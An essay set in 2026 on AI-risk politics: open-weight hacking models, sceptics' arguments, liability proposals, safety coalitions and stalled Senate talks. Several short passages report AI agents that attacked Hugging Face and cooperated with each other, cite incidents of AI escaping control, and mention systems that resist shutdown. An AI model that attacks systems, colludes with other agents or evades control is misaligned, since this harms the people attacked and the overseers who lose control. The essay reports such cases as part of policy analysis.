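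In 2024, the US government's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but advised the government to keep monitoring them so that it could act if the danger grew. That was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it is little help in deciding whether to restrict a downloadable model that could hack as well as Claude Mythos.

The answer also depends on the kind of attack. If a model finds a flaw in a web browser, the maker can fix it and send the update to every user within days. Even a fast vaccine against a new pathogen takes months to produce, and it can't reach everyone the way a software update can. Wide access to a good hacking model could therefore leave software safer after a dangerous few weeks, but wide access to a model that designs pathogens would probably help attackers more than defenders.

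Officials' reactions to Mythos support part of Petti's case. CEPA's *Setting AI Rules of Engagement* reports that the governor of the Bank of England pressed for access to Mythos because he feared it could "crack the whole cyber-risk world open". The Cato Institute noted that the US government may have denied itself the protection Mythos offers by blacklisting Anthropic, although some agencies decided to use it anyway. Defenders need access to powerful models. Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos showed that they can have it before everyone else, but then somebody has to choose the defenders. Anthropic chose them itself, which should bother a libertarian less than a government list would, but most people were still left out.

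For those worried about AI escaping control, a further problem with Zuckerberg's proposal is that it assumes each person will be able to direct a superintelligence, which safety researchers doubt. If nobody can, distributing it widely creates more opportunities for something to go wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated, so rival systems may not keep one another in check.

### The doomsdays that didn't come

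Rikki Schlott, a libertarian commentator, said she gets suspicious when the whole public abruptly turns "very populist and passionate" about something, in a clip that Cato posted in September with *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*. In November, Schlott (2026) argued in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* that technology has historically made lives better. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) describe fear of AI as a "technopanic", an intense public reaction to new media or technologies.

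CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* lists some failed predictions. In 1964 The New Republic announced an age of famine, and in the early 1970s others wrote that the planet could not support four billion people. It now has eight billion. The list also includes a 2019 prediction about the next pandemic, which is an odd choice because a pandemic began within months and killed at least seven million people.

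Libertarians can cite overpopulation as more than a failed prediction, because governments coerced people in response to the fear. India sterilised more than six million men in a single year in the mid-1970s, many of them under pressure from officials, and China limited most couples to one child from 1980. The predicted famines would not have come even without these measures.

Michael Lind isn't a libertarian and has long favoured an active industrial policy, but he sides with libertarians here and makes a related comparison with the pandemic. His UnHerd essay *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026) is subtitled "Rushed regulation is bad regulation". Covid shows that frightened governments can do harm, since long school closures set many children back. But the virus was real, and waiting can do harm too. When infections double every three days, a week's delay means about five times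 as many. Whether AI calls for speed or patience depends on how quickly its dangers grow, and we can't learn that from Covid.

Using a track record requires deciding which past cases are relevant, which statisticians call the reference-class problem. Several groupings are defensible, and they give different answers. If AI belongs with all the new technologies that frightened people, it will probably be fine. If it belongs with technologies whose own inventors warned of mass death, the group is much smaller and includes nuclear weapons. AI could also belong with the arrival of a more capable species, which has often ended badly for the less capable one.

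*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a more careful version of the sceptics' case. It cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research as evidence that experts tend to overestimate risks from their own field, and that forecasts quickly become less accurate the further ahead they look. Both are good reasons to distrust a precise p(doom). The essay also notes that humanity has never gone extinct, but calls this only "mild comfort".

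Past false alarms are only mildly comforting, because only survivors can look back on them. Suppose humanity has faced 20 dangers, each with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all of them is about 36 percent, but historians in any surviving world would see 20 false alarms, just as if none of the dangers had been real.

History is still useful despite survivorship bias, because smaller disasters leave plenty of witnesses. If new technologies often came close to wiping out humanity, some of them should have killed a tenth of the population, and none has. This is evidence that most inventions are not that dangerous. It is less informative about AI, because no earlier invention could make its own plans.

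Some predictions also fail because people act on them. After chemists warned that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer is recovering. A comment on Roots of Progress, a pro-technology newsletter, credits containment structures and other safety engineering with helping to prevent casualties from nuclear power. Plant breeders alarmed by hunger helped prevent the famines that The New Republic had predicted.

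Libertarians can reply that these successes came from invention or from narrow rules. The ozone treaty banned particular chemicals for which industry could find substitutes, without giving anyone general authority over chemistry. This is close to Huddleston's view that people have found better answers to past dangers than shutting down innovation. It is a good argument about which remedy to choose, but people have to take the warning seriously before they look for a remedy.

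### Two probabilities

Whether a strict rule does more good than harm depends on how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe and how much it raises the chance of entrenched state power, meaning a tyranny that nobody can remove. The table uses invented numbers for two people, one worried about AI and one sceptical. Both think a ban would cut the risk of catastrophe by 40 percent and audits would cut it by 10 percent. They also agree on how each rule would affect the chance of entrenched state power.

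| Person and rule | Catastrophe | Entrenched state power | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, no rule | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Worried, audits | 9% | 2.1% | 11.1% |
| Worried, ban | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Sceptical, no rule | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Sceptical, audits | 0.9% | 2.1% | 3% |
| Sceptical, ban | 0.6% | 4% | 4.6% |

The last column adds the two risks, on the assumption that the two disasters can't both happen. If the disasters are equally bad, the worried person should support the ban and the sceptic should oppose it, even though they agree about how governments behave. For the worried person, the ban cuts the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points and raises the risk of tyranny by two. If it raised the risk of tyranny by five, the worried person should oppose it too.

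Someone who thinks tyranny is half as bad as extinction, because even long tyrannies have ended, should count only half of the added risk of tyranny. The worried person would then accept a ban that raised that risk by up to eight points, but the sceptic would still reject it. A fuller calculation would also include ordinary harms, such as delayed medicines.

Nobody has good estimates for the first two columns. Petti describes how a ban might lead to tyranny but does not say how likely that is, and supporters of a ban seldom estimate it either. A ban could even reduce the risk of tyranny, if unrestricted AI would do more than a safety agency to help a ruler stay in power.

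### Liability, insurance and disclosure

In the table, audits leave the sceptic no worse off overall and still help the worried person. The two sides are most likely to agree on narrow tools like this. Londono writes in the Washington Examiner that a light touch means only that the government should avoid rigid rules, not that it should do nothing.

Steven Greenhut is more pessimistic, arguing in Reason that legislatures struggle to fix the computers at the Department of Motor Vehicles, so they can't hope to control "black boxes" that baffle even their creators. He expects new AI laws mainly to produce lawsuits. Yet he also cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's count of 1,664 real incidents of AI escaping control in 2026. His point about black boxes is a reason to doubt clever technical rules, but also to doubt that the creators can keep AI under control. And many libertarians want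 lawsuits in place of permits. A company that must pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful, and no official has to approve its product in advance.

Lind also prefers existing law, with modifications, because AI does different things in medicine, commerce and war. He notes that in September Trump and Lina Khan, who agree on little, both pointed to existing laws. Khan said that prosecutors could already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous products. But she also wants to pursue new rules, and she estimates the risk at 15 percent, so she offers little support for the view that fear of extinction is a panic.

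Liability works badly for the largest disasters. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion plans to release a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion. But the lab can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It would refuse to spend $50 billion to remove the risk, although everyone else would want it to. Liability would not work at all after human extinction, because no courts would be left and there would be nobody to sue.

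The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution. When an AI causes a small accident that could easily have been a huge one, courts would add punitive damages for the risk the company took with everyone else's lives. Labs would then have to pay for near misses, while people are still alive to collect damages. Judges would have to estimate how close an accident came to disaster, which is hard, and the proposal helps only if small accidents come first.

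Weil would also require labs to carry insurance. Insurers can do some of a regulator's work, because they charge more for dangerous behaviour. Lind accepts that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body that crash-tests cars, is one of the few cases where private self-regulation has handled serious dangers. The institute has thousands of crashes a year to learn from. Insurers have no such record for superintelligence. Private insurers also would not cover the worst case for nuclear power, which is one reason American law has, since 1957, capped what nuclear companies must pay after an accident.

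Disclosure rules give officials even less power. Dean Ball, a policy analyst from free-market circles and the lead writer of the Trump White House's AI plan, opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. He grew more concerned as models learned to reason, and a year later he supported SB 53, a disclosure law. He looks for rules that would be worth having whether or not the worst fears come true. A company that has to publish its safety plan can still release a dangerous model, but outsiders can more easily notice and sue.

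Vitalik Buterin, who helped create the cryptocurrency Ethereum, shares both the fear of AI and the libertarians' fear of concentrated power. In January 2025 he proposed starting with liability and, if that proved too weak, having a way to cut the world's AI computing by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only if three international bodies each signed a permission every week. Each signature would cover every chip in the world, so the bodies could not stop a single company's chips to punish it, as the Pentagon punished Anthropic, but they would still need the power to switch off most of the world's AI.

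## How has the safety field changed its alliances and message, and has it worked?

The AI safety field is too small to get any remedy for AI's dangers passed into law on its own, whether disclosure rules or Buterin's switch for AI chips. Its campaigners have therefore looked for allies among unions, churches, parents' groups and the populist right. They have also talked less about the odds of extinction and more about jobs, children and corporate power. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter in 2023, has organised much of this effort.

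### A fight over state laws

The allies first came together to stop a moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans in Congress tried to attach to a budget bill in the summer of 2025. Andrews describes in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* how Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worked out a milder version with Ted Cruz that would have lasted five years and exempted some laws on children's safety and people's likenesses. Blackburn then backed out and joined the Democrats in opposing the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it.

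That December, House Republicans gave up on a second attempt, through the annual defence bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes the opposition as a coalition of child-safety groups, safety advocates, leftists such as Bernie Sanders, and Trump supporters such as Steve Bannon, the president's former chief strategist.

People who want to block a bill don't have to agree on much else. Tennessee had a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices, while safety advocates wanted to save California's rules on frontier models. The victory was also incomplete, because that same month Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws.

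### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement with a possible goal for such a coalition. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Bannon, Geoffrey Hinton, and Prince Harry and Meghan among the early signatories.

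The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists among the signatories the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on the subject.

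The list of signatories is good evidence against the charge that talk of extinction is a sales pitch. Sam Altman and other heads of labs helped make the one-sentence 2023 statement famous, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't sign this one. The signatories also include a retired admiral and a papal adviser, who don't belong to the closed subculture that David Karpf describes.

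But the statement offered nothing to people whom AI was already harming, and it didn't explain how a ban would work. The institute defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. A lab can't be sure before training whether its next model will meet that definition, so somebody would have to decide which projects to stop. The statement also didn't set a threshold for scientific consensus. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures and not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement that nobody can meet has the same effect as a ban.

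The institute also released a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should wait until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported the status quo of largely unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because people who did not support the status quo may want something milder than a ban or be undecided.

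### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The institute's next text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), was much broader. Published on 4 March, it has 33 principles, though AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported 34. They are grouped under five headings: human control, concentrated power, the protection of childhood and family life, personal liberty, and the accountability of AI companies. So far, 908 people and 313 organisations have signed, including Bannon, Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

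One principle repeats the October demand on superintelligence, and a few others would require an off-switch or forbid systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown, but the word "extinction" doesn't appear. Most of the principles address issues other than losing control of AI. They would make developers test chatbots for effects on suicidal users, require labels on AI-generated content, deny AI legal personhood and allow criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

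This largely answers the objection that other harms matter more, since many of the principles would benefit a parent or a teacher even if superintelligence never arrived. The declaration also addresses the socialists' complaint by opposing AI monopolies, government bailouts and regulatory capture. Meredith Whittaker, whom Jacobin quoted on venture capital's need for hype, signed it.

The 33 principles do much less for the AI ethics field. None of them mentions discrimination, policing or welfare benefits. So the Detroit man whom police jailed over a false face match and the Dutch parents accused of fraud would have to rely on general promises of transparency and liability.

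The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the union federation's technology arm, also wanted more. In a separate supplement, it supported "the spirit" of the principles but called for stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection, civil rights and a say in how researchers develop AI. The supplement rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. The declaration's promise that people should share AI's benefits "broadly" does little for a truck driver who loses a job to AI.

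### The workers' letter

In spring 2026, three AI safety groups signed a letter, written by other organisations, that asked Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI legislation. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), 40 organisations delivered the letter. The institute, a left-leaning think tank, led the effort with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups. The signatories included the Service Employees International Union, the Writers Guild of America West and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed from the start, and the Future of Life Institute joined after the letter had gone to Congress.

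The letter praises bills on workplace surveillance, civil rights and labour market data. It asks for federal rules that set "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states can go further. It does not mention superintelligence or extinction.

For the safety groups, this was a direct answer to Liz Shuler's complaint that few discussions of AI centre on working people. It was also in their own interest, because a federal law that limited how strict state rules could be would threaten rules on frontier models as well as those on automated firing. But adding a name to a letter after its delivery requires almost no sacrifice. The alliance would face a harder test if Congress offered strict rules for frontier models in exchange for overriding the states' labour laws, because the safety groups would then have to choose between their main goal and their new allies.

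### What the alliances cost

The case against sharing a platform with Bannon is that it makes him more respectable. He spent four months in prison in 2024 for defying a subpoena from the congressional committee investigating the attack on the Capitol, and he campaigns for mass deportations. A group that defends foreign students from the State Department's AI-assisted visa cancellations has good reason not to appear with him.

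His allies can reply that signing a text commits people only to that text, and that a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and therefore some Republican support. This is a strong argument if Bannon brings Republican votes, but he hadn't brought many by the time of the declaration. Republican-led states were failing to advance AI bills that same month, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). In Florida, the Republican speaker of the state House preferred to leave AI to Washington, although Governor Ron DeSantis had promoted the bills.

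The alliance's disagreements were visible at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute held in Washington on 15 September, a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The speakers included clergy, two Hollywood actors and parents of children who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Sanders called regulation of AI "as American as apple pie" and urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI.

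Bannon spoke next and, like Sanders, attacked the industry's "oligarchs", but he wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI ecosystem from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, concludes that the speakers agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what these should be. A government could combine the two policies on China, as the United States did with the Soviet Union when it kept trade controls while negotiating nuclear treaties. But it would have to decide which comes first, and China has less reason to accept a pause if it can't get the chips either way.

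Mustafa Suleyman's signature shows how loosely people can read the declaration. Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports that the organisers deliberately left out top industry figures such as Altman and Elon Musk. Yet the first four signatories listed include Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI division. In November 2025 he had announced a Microsoft team to pursue "humanist superintelligence". He may believe that his version would meet the declaration's conditions, but every other lab could claim the same about its own.

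Two of the best-known AI ethics organisations, the AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, did not sign the workers' letter, though the organisers may not have asked them. Data & Society and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which both work on present harms, did sign it.

Critics like Emily Bender would find the declaration harder to sign than the workers' letter. They think superintelligence is imaginary, so a pledge to prohibit it would do no direct harm, but signing it would endorse a belief that Bender has spent years attacking. Softer language about jobs and children can't solve this problem while the ban stays in the text.

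### Jobs and children before extinction

The 2023 statement gave extinction as the only reason to worry about AI. When the Future of Life Institute announced the superintelligence statement in 2025, it listed job losses and disempowerment first, followed by the loss of freedoms, dignity and control, then threats to national security, and finally extinction, which it introduced with the word "even".

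By 2026 the safety field had shifted the focus of its message to children. In March DeSantis told Florida's agencies to work with the institute on a curriculum for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The institute spent $8 million on an advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human" in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

The institute publishes its views on superintelligence openly, so critics would have a weak case if they accused it of using children to disguise a campaign about extinction. People can also care about both. The strategy carries a more serious risk. If Congress protected children from chatbots and did nothing else, the family groups would have most of what they wanted, and the safety field would lose some of their attention.

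Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the opposite choice. Yudkowsky didn't sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares suggest that nobody should own more than about eight of 2024's best AI chips without international monitoring.

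Soares also defended bluntness as a tactic in "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger", an essay published a few months before the book. He argued that people who apologise for their fears teach listeners that the fears are embarrassing. In his experience, officials responded better to someone who stated the danger plainly. That is plausible, but his evidence comes from conversations with people who had agreed to meet him. The book became a New York Times bestseller, which shows that many people will pay to read a blunt message but not that it persuaded anyone who disagreed.

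Coxon's post can also be compared with one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Sharma warned only that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about 1 million views in two days, according to Lichtenberg. Coxon's post was much more specific and drew a hundred times as many within days. But Coxon wrote after the summer's hacking incidents, so bluntness may explain little of the difference.

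Cal Newport makes the strongest complaint about blunt warnings. He finds the AI companies' "doom trolling" hypocritical and argues that it also damages the mental health of tens of millions of people. One reader who replied was just entering adulthood and hoped to live quietly, make art and retire to build model trains.

The charge of hypocrisy doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who sell no AI and already work to stop the people who build it. Newport's point about anxiety still applies to them, because a warning frightens readers no matter who wrote it. But doctors also frighten patients, and we judge them by whether the diagnosis is right and the patient can do something about it. Newport wants the labs to behave like ordinary consumer companies and affirm that they don't intend to cause existential damage, but such a promise would reassure people without making anything safer.

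The message became blunter again after the summer of 2026. The declaration had avoided the word "extinction", but six months later, on 16 September, safety, consumer and family organisations warned of it in a letter to the Senate, writing that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Common Cause, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed the letter, published by ARI (2026), alongside the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode. They asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government, independent audits and no weakening of strong state laws.

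### Testing the message

Campaigners could learn which message works by randomly assigning people to read different ones. Few experiments on AI risk have tested the choices campaigners face, such as whether to emphasize extinction or jobs, or whether the message should come from a scientist or a pastor.

The Zurich experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are the largest relevant test, but they measured worry rather than support for a law. Field tested written warnings on AI experts, but the test was too small to detect a moderate effect.

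In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine learning researchers to rate several introductions to AI risk. The participants tended to prefer those written by other machine learning researchers for a technical audience. This fits the common-sense view that people listen to their peers, but the sample was small, and the texts differed in much more than authorship.

Research on election advertising suggests roughly how large an effect to expect. In 2020 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published 59 randomised experiments on 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race, with about 34,000 participants. The average advertisement moved people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect varied little with the message or the sponsor.

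In the Zurich experiments, extinction headlines shifted people's views of AI's capability to cause existential harm about five times as far. Most Americans already had firm opinions about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, while many have barely thought about rogue AI. A single message can therefore change their views of AI more, but opponents of regulation can also change those views, for example by warning that China will win.

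Detecting small differences also requires large samples. Suppose one message persuades 50 percent of people to support a safety law and another persuades 53 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 4,400 people for each message. A campaign that tests five messages on a thousand people will mostly choose between them by luck.

### Do voters share their intellectuals' doubts?

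Polls by party give little sign that voters on either side are as sceptical of AI risk as their side's writers. The workers' letter cites polling in which 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted to keep existing rules for AI security. Smaller majorities, 63 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans, favoured new regulations to protect society, a very small gap for American politics. In 2025 the Pew Research Center also found that about half of each party felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

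None of those questions was about superintelligence. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a February survey of 1,004 likely voters, came closer. The pollsters weighted the sample by 2024 presidential vote, which split almost evenly, so we can calculate the minimum support in each half even without separate figures for each party. If 80 percent of all voters hold a view, at least 60 percent of each half must hold it, because the other half can't exceed 100 percent.

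| Position | All likely voters | Lowest possible share of either half |
|---|---|---|
| Humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits | 80% | 60% |
| Protect children from manipulative AI | 73% | 46% |
| Make AI companies legally responsible for harms | 72% | 44% |
| Prohibit superintelligence until proven safe | 69% | 38% |

Even in the most lopsided case, nearly two in five voters on the less worried side wanted to prohibit superintelligence until somebody proved it safe. The true share is probably higher, since that case assumes the other side was unanimous and no party ever is.

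These figures still overstate agreement with the safety field. The pollsters worked for a group that campaigns for the policies, and they asked people to choose between pairs of opposing statements. In the first pair, the alternative to human control was fast, lightly regulated AI, which only 10 percent chose. Fewer people would probably have supported the policies if the question had mentioned losing out on new medicines or China taking the lead. People can also want to prohibit superintelligence because they fear for their jobs, without believing that it could kill them.

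Party affiliation is also a poor guide to which communities reject AI risk concern. Most Democrats aren't socialists and most Republicans aren't libertarians, so a poll of either party could easily miss the views of people who read Jacobin or Reason. But the polls do make it hard for either magazine's sceptics to claim that they speak for a wider public.

Agreement between the parties may not last, either. In 2017 the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that Trump held a liberal position on an issue and others that he held a conservative one. Many adopted whichever position they were told he held. All of the polls cited above were taken before Trump called the September alarm a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy".

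### The Senate talks

The alarm reached the Senate when a bill was already in progress. On 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon resigned, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was negotiating with two Republicans, Cruz and the majority leader John Thune. Gold's sources thought their bill was the only one with a chance before 2027 and that the senators might introduce it the following week.

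Coxon's resignation made the bill more urgent but didn't start it. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, writes that the resignation largely motivated the bill, but the timing suggests a smaller role. Labs and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft by 10 September, and few offices write a bill in two days. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that the bill built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had steered through committee in the previous Congress.

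The senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were meeting a "duty of care" by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Cruz described the draft's purpose more narrowly, as dealing with catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", whereas Coxon had warned about machines that improve themselves until nobody can control them.

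The negotiators soon disagreed about how far to go (Gold (2026), *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was outside the talks and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. Punchbowl's sources blamed part of the delay on Anthropic, whose researchers had set off the alarm, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. They said the company wanted AI developers to have to disclose risks publicly but objected to one of the bill's main powers, which would let the Commerce Department continue to seek injunctions (court orders to stop an activity).

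Republican leaders felt little pressure to hurry. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could "self-regulate" and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its weekly policy lunch on 15 September.

By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both told Everett and Gold that no committee would act before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said he was "frustrated" and that any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks after the election. The only AI measure with a plausible chance before then was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from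 AI development* (2026).

The election then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, and AI became an issue in their leadership contest. Senator John Hickenlooper asked the candidates for majority leader to make AI safety one of three priorities, alongside affordability and accountability. Hickenlooper (2026) began with young people's careers, energy bills and farmers' water, then turned to catastrophic incidents and a possible ban on AI that improves itself. The Future of Life Institute had chosen a similar order a year earlier, though a Colorado senator could have raised water without its influence.

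Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the post, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers and a joint congressional committee (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). A new majority leader can schedule hearings and votes. But Trump can veto any bill that passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

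### Campaigns or events?

The campaigns overlapped with the change in public mood, but the timing alone does not show that they caused it. Lichtenberg reports that several polling organisations saw public opinion turn against data centres in February and March 2026. The institute launched its advertising campaign in February and its declaration in March.

The advertisements are unlikely to explain much of that. About 30 million people live in the five states, so $8 million comes to roughly 26 cents per person. The change in the polls was also nationwide, and people complained mainly about electricity prices and other local effects. Researchers could still test the campaign's effect by comparing those five states with similar neighbours before and after it ran, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

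Individual politicians' positions are just as hard to explain. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Pro-Human Assembly, according to *“Hit the brakes”: Sanders and Bannon unite on AI* (Stan, 2026). That was also eight days after Coxon's resignation and less than two months after news of the Hugging Face attack. Any of these events could have persuaded her, or she could have been considering a pause for months.

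The resignations are a better test because the argument stayed nearly the same. Hinton, Jan Leike and Sharma had also left their companies with warnings about safety, but their departures drew far less reaction than Coxon's. By September, however, AI agents had broken into real companies, and many voters were already angry about data centres. Events therefore explain the size of the alarm much better than any improvement in the message.

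The safety field did influence how people understood those events. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but outside investigators, including the philanthropically funded Redwood Research, established how the agents had behaved. Without them, Congress would have had to rely on OpenAI's account. Funding research may have helped the campaign more than buying advertisements.

Campaigners can also take credit for having proposals ready, since legislators can use a political opening only if somebody has already drafted the text. In September 2025, before the superintelligence statement came out, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced their bill to make the Energy Department test advanced AI. When the alarm came a year later, senators had that bill and several others to choose from. The OpenAI executive Chris Lehane wrote on 9 September that the "policy window is open, for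 now".

The clearest successes came in the states, and they didn't depend on Coxon. California's legislature had finished its session when he resigned, and Governor Newsom signed two more safety bills it had passed. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. Illinois had already required yearly audits. In Congress, where the coalition had its most famous supporters and the alarm was loudest, talks were at a standstill three weeks after the resignation.
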